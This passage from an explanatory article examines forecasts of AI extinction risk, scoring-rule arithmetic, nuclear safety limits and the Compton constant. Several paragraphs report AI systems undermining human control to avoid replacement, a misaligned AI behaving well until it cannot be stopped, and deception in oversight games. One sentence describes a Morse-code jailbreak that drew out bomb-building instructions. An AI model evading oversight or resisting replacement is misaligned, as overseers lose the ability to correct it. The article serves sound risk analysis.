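| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
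| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

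Todd's two benchmark forecasts were well above average but still far too low. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

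Some scorings are more favorable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judged their predicted dates for 32 milestones about right overall. So forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Todd's explanation is that progress sped up after 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the two trends.

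These comparisons mostly concern central estimates, but calibration also depends on how wide a range people give. Carlini, a computer scientist who studies AI security, asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on AI progress by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question, and it affected both people who expected a lot from AI and people who expected little.

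### Does faster progress mean a higher risk?

The superforecasters gave some of the lowest probabilities of extinction and were among the furthest wrong about AI progress. Their errors about progress don't show that their extinction estimates are also too low, because those estimates depend both on how powerful they expect AI to become and on how likely they think powerful AI is to kill everyone. Benchmark scores can test only their expectations about power.

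In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If a sceptic raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise by a factor of 10/9, from 0.12% to about 0.13%, assuming all the danger comes from such AI.

The speed of progress can also matter because, if powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it and more years of exposure to it before 2100. The institute's expert panel gave a median 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so an expert who becomes convinced that progress is rapid has reason to raise her overall estimate. But how much she raises it depends on her own view of how dangerous rapid progress is, and no one has scored that view for accuracy.

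In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can use the test to check whether a model matches the virologists, but not whether the 1.5% forecast is right.

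Todd's results also show that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though AI had become much more capable than they predicted. Still, anyone whose low estimate of extinction depended on slow AI progress has lost much of the reason for it.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggeration?

Extinction estimates often differ at the low end of the scale, where one person says 1% and another says one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a very long track record could not show which of them to believe. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes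 below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit like G's.

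These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. One of them may get more events that are hard to predict, and this luck affects the scores far more than G's tiny disadvantage does. If ε is the lowest probability G will state, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. In most tournaments, though, people answer the same questions. If F and G did too, they would get identical scores on every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out.

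The following calculation for that case is this reference's own, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. It uses the logarithmic score:

1. Take an event whose true probability p is below ε. If it doesn't happen, F beats G by ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), which is very close to ε − p. If it does happen, G beats F by ln(ε/p).
2. F's average lead on that event is therefore about (ε − p) − p·ln(ε/p).
3. Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives F's average lead per question, counting the many questions on which they tie. It comes to ε²/4, or 0.000025 when ε is 0.01.
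4. The variance of the lead per question is also about ε²/4. Nearly all of it comes from the few rare events that happen.
5. Over N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(Nε²/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so N = 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000.

For the Brier score, the average lead per question is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. Both results assume F's total lead follows a bell curve. This makes them slightly too low, because the total depends on whether about five very unlikely events happen. Allowing for this raises the figures to about 140,000 and 100,000.

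So separating F from G takes roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, not a hundred million or a trillion. Only about 1,000 of them concern events with a probability below 1%, and the other 99,000 don't help.

Even 100,000 questions is far more than any human forecaster has answered. IARPA's tournaments had about 500 questions in four years, and the question writers tried to leave out events this unlikely. An organiser could save effort by asking only about very rare events, and an AI forecaster could easily answer a thousand such questions, but the number needed rises as the events get rarer. Catching a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 10,000 questions about events rarer than that, and for a limit of one in a million it would take more than 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers are too high, but their conclusion holds for the smallest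 probabilities in this debate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a person who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster should lean towards the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Her best answer under any proper scoring rule is the average, about 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But she should also be equally willing to buy or sell, for 3.4 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, so she isn't exaggerating when she says 3.4%.

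Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefits of their forecasting methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and they note in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody has tested whether teams of superforecasters can handle extreme risks. The paper replies to Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" that tries to assess such risks through tournaments instead of more rigorous statistical methods. Tetlock's team argues that governments still have to decide which threats to prepare for, and can't do so without judging probabilities. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

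### What about people who say 10%?

Hubinger's figure is well above the range in which scoring rules have trouble telling good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 29 independent events, and none of them happens. If 10% were right, the chance of that result would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. So 29 questions are enough to raise serious doubts about her forecasts, compared with the thousand needed to expose G.

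However, the 29 events have to be of the kind she gets wrong. She might be well calibrated on elections, where events she gives a 10% chance happen a tenth of the time, but also give 10% to global disasters whose true chance is 1 in 1,000. If two of her 200 forecasts concern such disasters, her overestimates worsen her average Brier score by only about 0.0001, which nobody would notice.

A good record with ordinary 10% forecasts shows that a forecaster knows what 10% means, which many people evidently don't. To show that her 10% for extinction is right, we would need to compare it with similar events, and there are too few of them.

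### Engineers rarely find out either

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviewed evidence from several fields on whether experts can judge the risk of major accidents. It found little evidence that engineers' estimates of rare accidents have passed the tests that p(doom) estimates have not.

People become expert at a task by practising it and learning how well they did, but someone who estimates the chance of a rare accident almost never finds out how accurate the estimate was. Rae and Alexander cite an analysis which found that even the least demanding failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate. They argue that an expert who says such a system meets its target is in practice endorsing the design and the care that went into it, even if she expresses this as a probability, which nobody will be able to check.

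Experts don't do especially well in experiments. In one study, insurance underwriters judged risks of death in the population only slightly better than lay people did, even though they regularly saw such data at work. Even this small advantage tends to disappear when experts forecast events that haven't happened yet. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. A review of eight other comparisons between experts and lay people found that none had measured how accurate the risk estimates were.

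Rae and Alexander think expert judgement deserves special weight where the expert understands the mechanism and the mechanism is local. Engineers can predict how a loaded structure will behave or how a fire will spread because a few physical laws govern the result. Predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is a similar task, but predicting how governments will respond is not. Extinction from AI has little relevant history, and nobody understands its causes well. Rae and Alexander write that all forms of expertise are weakest under these conditions.

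Engineers who estimate the probability of rare disasters don't have a better forecasting record than AI researchers. Their advantage is that they can often explain, part by part, how a machine works and what would make it fail. When they can't, as with the failure of three control rods from a common cause in the Reactor Safety Study, their estimate may be as much a guess as anyone's estimate of the probability of AI extinction.

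Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated formulas for combining forecasts of risk produce better results than a simple average. Averaging helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. When everyone is wrong in the same direction, the average is no better than the forecast of a person picked at random. Nearly all of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too low, so averaging them could do little to reduce the error.

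### From smaller losses to larger ones

Forecasters can get more feedback by forecasting smaller disasters, which happen more often. Tetlock is part of a project that does this, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that this approach is attractive because people can observe smaller losses of life and money, which might tell us something about larger risks.

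The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) are AI models. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO launched with four models, and its headline figure is their median. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the median forecasts of the institute's human experts on a similar question. As before, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

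| AI causes a catastrophe | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models also forecast the total harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions. These forecasts use a series of thresholds, each set as a number of deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

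A good record on the lower thresholds would be evidence about forecasts of catastrophe only if the smaller incidents and the catastrophe had the same causes. Engineers could learn about core melts from the German reactor's faulty shutdown system because the same fault could have led to one. A wave of AI-assisted ransomware would mostly show how criminals use AI. Incidents in which a system evades its makers' control are closer to what Hubinger fears. But if a dangerous AI behaved well until people could no longer stop it, such incidents might stay small and rare until the catastrophe.

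Even if small and large AI disasters share a cause, estimating the rate of large ones from small ones requires knowing how quickly disasters become rarer as losses grow. Suppose researchers have measured how often AI incidents kill 1,000 people and want to estimate how often they would kill 800 million. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event five times rarer, the larger disaster is about 13,000 times rarer than the smaller one. If each tenfold increase makes it ten times rarer, the larger disaster is 800,000 times rarer. These answers differ by a factor of 60, and data on small incidents may fit both assumptions about equally well. The thresholds make the estimate harder because they mix deaths with money. If most incidents count because of financial damage, a record of accurate forecasts would mainly show that the models can forecast financial damage.

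The models' skill on ordinary questions would also have to carry over to questions about AI catastrophe. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which asks ordinary questions and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. But Alexander describes AI progress as an anomaly on which the best human and AI forecasters have been too cautious every year. He also reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO uses conditional questions to link risk to AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be at the upper end of its own expectations, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

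Agreement among the models would add little evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models cited surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls and other human writing. The forecasts for 2050 from AIRO's four models vary more, from 1.5% to 7.5%, but these models can search the web, where they may find the human experts' figures.

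If no catastrophe happens by September 2027, that will barely distinguish AIRO's forecast of 0.01% from someone else's 1%. AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses over the same months are worth scoring because they could prove plainly wrong.

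## Do safety limits still matter if the estimate is unreliable?

Nobody can show that Hubinger's 10% is right, but a defender of the plane story can reply that the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. Engineers accept only tiny risks of disaster. If a stated chance of extinction is a million times their limit, the true risk would still be a thousand times the limit even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. This argument needs only a rough estimate, but it also needs a limit, and the choice of limit affects the result as much as the estimate does.

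Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has proposed a safety limit. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that the companies can cut the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He said their chief executives instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

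### What American regulators ask of a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986, after the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision proposed by the commission's staff, includes these figures:

- **Core damage.** Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. NRC guidance to its staff gives the same figure.
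- **Large early release.** A large, early escape of radioactive material should happen less than once in 100,000 years.
- **Individual death.** For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents kill roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so this comes to about 5 in 10 million.

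Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the core damage figure and about 50 times stricter than the one for individual deaths, so it isn't in line with either. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell has also used a different nuclear figure, arguing that we accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown. A stricter limit for AI is easy to defend, since a damaged core may harm nobody outside the plant, while a superintelligence beyond human control might kill everyone. But the limit is Russell's own judgement about AI, and he can't cite the nuclear regulator as the authority for it.

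### From a decade to a year

These limits are annual, while most estimates of extinction cover decades. A probability P over T years is equivalent to an annual risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) if the risk is the same every year. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast extinction by 2100, so for them T is 78.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Annual risk | Compared with the core damage figure | Compared with the individual death figure | Compared with Russell's limit |
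|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times higher | 21,000 times higher | 1 million times higher |
| AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times higher | 780 times higher | 39,000 times higher |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | half as high | 100 times higher | 4,900 times higher |

Dividing Hubinger's figure by a thousand gives an annual risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is still a thousand times Russell's limit. The sceptics' final median in the adversarial collaboration was a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and even that implies an annual risk about 1,600 times the limit. But the superforecasters' figure meets the core damage benchmark without any discount, and Hubinger's would meet it if divided by 105.

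The core damage figure is the wrong one to compare with extinction, though, because it measures damage to a machine. If each of 100 American reactors only just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 1% a year. That equals Hubinger's estimate of the annual chance of extinction, but extinction would be far worse. The individual death figure is a fairer comparison because it measures one person's chance of dying in a year, and extinction would kill that person too. By that standard, even the superforecasters' estimate is about 100 times too high.

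The constant annual rate is an assumption too, and most forecasters in this debate would reject it. The AI models in AIRO forecast a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, but their forecast for the first 12 months was only 0.01%. If nearly all of Hubinger's 10% belongs to the year in which someone first runs a self-improving system, the risk is close to 10% that year and close to zero in every other year. The risk would then not exceed an annual limit until that year, so a regulator would do better to apply the limit to each new system before anyone trains or runs it.

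### How far can the discount go?

Dividing someone's estimate by a thousand is a crude way to express doubt. An official could instead ask how likely Hubinger is to be right. If she assumes there is no risk if he is wrong, her own estimate is 10% multiplied by the chance that he is right. To get below Russell's limit, which allows about 1 in 10 million over ten years, she would have to put that chance below one in a million. To get below the individual death figure, she would have to put it below one in 20,000. The argument is hard to dismiss because few people could honestly claim to be that sure he is wrong about a question this complicated.

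Unfortunately, this argument is also hard to dismiss when the estimate is worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for their evidence, and they have none. But if a landing would mean extinction, the annual risk would still be about 8 in 100,000 after dividing their number by a thousand, or 8,000 times Russell's limit. A discount chosen in advance doesn't distinguish their forecast from Hubinger's, and the arithmetic provides no way to work out how much larger the discount for aliens should be.

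Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments about extinction risk to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. Similarly, if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any precaution. A fixed limit avoids this problem because a risk can fall below it. But people who set limits usually want them to be stricter for worse disasters. Suppose a country tolerates a one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, it could tolerate only a one-in-8-trillion annual chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people, and no one could show that any activity meets such a limit.

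The argument doesn't need a Pascalian probability. If the official gives Hubinger one chance in 100 of being right, her estimate of the annual risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 200 times the individual death figure. She does have to explain why she gives him one chance in 100 and the alien forecasters almost none. She could point out that he studies these systems for a living. She could also cite *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a document from a conference of more than 100 participants, which reports evidence of AI systems using their limited abilities to undermine human control, for example to avoid being replaced. Those are good reasons to take the danger seriously, and they don't depend on Hubinger's 10% estimate.

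### A limit for a particular machine

Engineers compare a safety limit with an analysis of a specified design. Travers asks for calculations about the plant as its owners actually built, operate and maintain it. Analysts should consider uncertainty about the inputs (such as how often a valve fails), the model (such as how it represents human behaviour) and whatever the analysis leaves out. They should also show which assumptions affect the answer most, and make their data and methods available for public review. Hubinger's estimate comes with none of this, and it doesn't refer to any particular system.

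The NRC doesn't treat the numbers as decisive either. The commission told its staff to describe the safety goals as "goals", not limits. The draft calls the objectives "aiming points" because the uncertainties are still large, and it warns against basing a licence on the objectives alone. A plant with a very low calculated risk still needs emergency planning and several layers of protection.

The commission's newest rules for reactors, known as Part 53, rely more on calculated risk. According to Mondaq's *What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, applicants propose their own risk measures and target levels, then demonstrate how their design protects the public. But some requirements need no probability. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a radiation dose limit of 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the site during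 certain accidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds a similar mixture in all five industries it examines, including aviation and finance, where regulators demand firm guarantees against some failures and estimated probabilities for the rest. AI developers struggle to give firm guarantees because they train their models on data and have no complete blueprint of how the models work.

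So it is misleading to say that AI "fails" the nuclear standard by a factor of a million. AI companies are more like a company that applies to run a reactor without any safety analysis. The regulator would refuse the licence because it had no risk estimate to consider, not because the estimate was too high. This comparison doesn't depend on anybody's p(doom).

The nuclear goals also contain a precedent for dealing with a danger that nobody can quantify. They leave out sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring its risk, but the commission still declared that everything necessary would be done to keep the danger very low. Losing control of an AI is more like sabotage than like a stuck valve, because a saboteur looks for ways around the safeguards and a misaligned AI might too.

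### What do people get for the risk?

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what people gain by taking it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with you and your family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but you might accept the same odds for an operation that was your only chance of surviving a disease.

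All of the estimates are far above Russell's limit, but the differences between them matter once we count the benefits of AI, which could be very large. Each year about 0.75% of the world's people die. On Hubinger's figure, AI adds roughly another 1% a year. Even if it prevented every other death over the decade, people would be slightly more likely to die than they are now. On the superforecasters' figure, AI would make up for the added risk if it prevented about one death in 150. This calculation ignores future generations and everything people value besides staying alive.

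The taxi passengers can also refuse the ride. People who live near a reactor have less choice, but the NRC held public workshops and meetings and invited comments before it adopted its safety goals. An AI company that risked human extinction would endanger people in every country, and most of them can't vote in the country that regulates it.

Regulators also consider the alternatives. One NRC goal is for nuclear power to be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating the same electricity. For an AI company, the alternative may be a less careful rival building the same system. If so, stopping one company might not reduce the risk. A limit on every developer would weaken this excuse for continuing, although it wouldn't bind developers in countries that refused to adopt it.

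### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to using p(doom) in policy is that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, some people would lose a lot and would be entitled to reasons they could check. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. They don't ask the same of people with low estimates unless someone uses a low estimate to restrict others.

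In a statement to the US Senate, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. Governments already require this of nuclear reactors, and an applicant can't get a reactor licence by pointing out that critics' estimates of the meltdown risk are guesswork.

Russell disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what should happen when nobody can show how large the risk is, so better guesses would not settle the matter. If a developer put the risk at one in a billion but couldn't support the figure, Russell would refuse permission, and Narayanan and Kapoor would see no grounds for a restriction. They would reach the same verdicts if a critic put it at 30% without support. A sound public analysis could lead them to agree, whether it showed that the risk was well below the limit or far above it.

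If no developer can meet Russell's rule, it amounts to a ban, and the government would owe the public a justification. That justification could rest on facts that anyone can check without trusting a forecaster. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2025 that none of the eight companies they examined had presented an explicit plan for controlling an AI smarter than humans. Some of the people running such companies say publicly that such an AI could be catastrophic.

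The weakness of this reply is that a regulator needs some reason to think a danger is real before it asks for proof of safety, and that requires a rough judgement of probability. Regulators don't ask toaster companies to prove that toasters won't cause human extinction, for example, because there is no reason to think they might. But judging whether a danger is real enough to require proof of safety is much easier than choosing between 1% and 10%, and the evidence about AI seems to me sufficient to justify that requirement.

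Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies should also have to do more good than harm if the danger is high. That is a fair test, and a government that applied both conditions would need measures that have few drawbacks if the danger is negligible and help a lot if it is high.

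### The Compton constant

If the builder has to demonstrate safety, someone must define what counts as a demonstration. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, defines it as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence and names it after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story the paper calls apocryphal, before the first atomic test in 1945, Compton and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000, and Compton supported the test. Other tellings give 3 in a million. The first figure is 3,000 times the annual limit Russell wants for AI, and the second is 300 times that limit.

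The constant describes one attempt to keep one new system under control, so it has the unit of exposure that a p(doom) lacks. Suppose the constant is p, companies make a new attempt every τ years, and any failure is permanent. The chance that humans are still in control after t years is then (1 − p)^(t/τ). With two attempts a year, that chance falls to one half after about 34 years if p is 1%, and after just over three years if p is 10%. At the same pace, meeting Russell's annual limit would require a p below one in 200 million. Making fewer attempts would also lower the risk, and governments could limit their number directly.

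To calculate p, a company would need at least the following:

1. A definition of the failure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.
2. A particular system, with a list of what it can access and who or what monitors it.
3. A list of the ways people could lose control, including handing it over gradually.
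4. The probability that each safeguard fails, and that several fail together.
5. An allowance for routes nobody thought of and for mistakes in the calculation.

A company could supply the definition and the description of the system now, but the failure probabilities are much harder to estimate. The physicists worrying about the atmosphere could compare the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose, but no comparable physical law lets anyone predict what a superintelligence will do. Tests also can't yet rule out a dangerous ability. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release.

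In four simulated games, Tegmark and his co-authors estimated that a weaker AI could successfully oversee a considerably stronger one 9% to 52% of the time. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark calculated the danger from a superintelligence to be 90%. But he and his co-authors acknowledge that their games are simplified and that the models were deceptive only because the researchers prompted them to be. Their results show how someone might start to measure p, but do not yet measure it.

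Tegmark wants several companies to calculate the constant by an agreed method, which he thinks would create political pressure to act on it. Their calculations would also need outside checks, because a company has an interest in a low answer, as NASA's managers had when they estimated the Shuttle's risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests that developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance.

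Even an honest, well-audited calculation could not show by itself that a system meets Russell's limit. Physicists understood bombs far better than anyone understands AI, and they still miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo. With the chances of error that Ord and his colleagues used in their example, the total risk would be at least one in a million, however small the calculated figure. That is a hundred times Russell's limit. To show a lower risk, the company would need several arguments for safety that were unlikely to fail together, such as the ones physicists gave for the collider at CERN.

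## Are engineering analogies honest in public warnings?

People who hear a warning on television can't ask the speaker to show how the risk was calculated, as a regulator can ask a company, so they depend heavily on the speaker's comparison. In the interview with Lester Holt, Aza Raskin asked viewers to imagine boarding a plane when "50% of the engineers that built the airplane" gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone, according to the transcript in *Video Link*. Parts of that comparison are fair, but others have no support.

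### The plane, piece by piece

| In the plane story | In the case of AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash kills everyone aboard | Extinction would kill everyone | Yes |
| The passengers had no say in how safe the plane is | Most people have no say in what AI companies build | Yes |
| Some of the builders have doubts | Some senior AI researchers say AI could kill everyone | Yes |
| The plane is finished | Nobody has built a superintelligence | No |
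| The 10% sounds like a crash rate | The 10% is a personal opinion | No |
| The engineers worked on this plane | The researchers had published papers on machine learning | Mostly not |
| A passenger can stay at the gate | Nobody can opt out of extinction | No |

The three points that carry over from the engineering analogy are serious. If a technology might kill everyone, the public never agreed to it, and some of its builders are afraid of it, then the builders owe everyone an explanation, even without the 10% figure.

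The other rows help explain why the story is so much more alarming than the survey behind it. Passengers know that airliners almost never crash, so an engineer who gives one a 10% chance of crashing must have found something badly wrong with it, such as a crack in the wing. The story therefore implies specific evidence strong enough to raise the estimate from one in several million to one in ten. AI researchers who say 10% didn't start from a known low rate, because none exists.

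The airplane analogy also misleads by implying that people can avoid the danger by not boarding. A nervous passenger who stays behind misses the trip but is safe from the crash. Refusing to use AI protects nobody from extinction, and a country that stops building it is still exposed to systems that other countries build, so "don't board" is poor advice. The analogy leaves out the possible benefits of AI too, though people board planes to get somewhere. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

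The 2026 Boeing version doesn't involve a finished plane, but it attributes the 10% figure to someone whose company has decades of crash records to draw on.

### Which half of the researchers?

In Raskin's analogy, "50% of the engineers" stands for half of AI researchers. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counts three uses of the claim about researchers in Harris and Raskin's talk and calls it false. That goes too far, because the people who answered AI Impacts' 2022 question about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, so at least half of them said 10% or more.

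Only 162 people answered that question, but AI Impacts had picked them at random from its respondents. Grace explains that this makes them an unbiased sample of the larger group. For a share near 50%, the margin of error with 162 answers is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/162), or about 8 percentage points. With the 661 answers from 2023, it is about 4 points.

These margins don't account for the more than four in five researchers who never replied. "Half" is also the highest of the four results from 2023, which ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. A fair summary is that roughly two-fifths to a half of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something about as bad. Giving that answer doesn't make extinction their main worry, as Karanam's survey showed.

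Even campaigners can get close to this. If Anyone Builds It reports the 48% figure from 2022 and keeps the survey's wording, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", though it describes the respondents as conference attendees, when AI Impacts had contacted people who published at the conferences. The television interview also included the finding that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which Raskin then turned into an analogy about a plane.

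### The case for telling people

People who build a dangerous technology know things about it that outsiders don't, including how worried their colleagues are. Moore (2018) describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. If Hubinger and his colleagues privately believed that AI could well kill everyone and told the public only that it "carries risks", they would be acting like those doctors. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that people start to lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good.

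The cancer comparison is limited because those doctors were diagnosing a disease with many past cases. Hubinger is more like a doctor who finds a shadow on a scan and has never seen one like it. That doctor should tell the patient about the shadow, express alarm, and explain that any survival rate offered is a guess.

A vague warning can also hide a high number, as in Alexander's Mars example. Dhami (2018) describes research showing that different people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty.

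Leaving out the number doesn't protect a speaker from criticism either. Forlini complained that Coxon, whose warning was mostly in words, suggested no new laws and named no leaders who should step down. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". But Lorenz wanted proof of specific negligence, which a percentage would not have provided.

Grace argues that even rough guesses were enough to disprove the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments have to guess at the danger whether they rush a technology or regulate it, and that it is better for them to act on a guess people can see.

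An everyday comparison can also be a useful check on the speaker, because people who discuss extinction probabilities at work every day may stop noticing how large they are. Axios describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" and notes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. A researcher who wouldn't board a plane with a 10% risk of crashing, but goes on building AI, should explain why they treat the two risks differently.

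### The case against the number

Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks researchers should warn people without giving percentages. Like Valentine, he argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public assumes an expert's number has evidence behind it. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody can do anything comparable for AI extinction.

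Gold also objects that Hubinger only graduated in 2019, but this argument is weaker, because more years in computing evidently don't solve the problem. Harford reports that Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, still says nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

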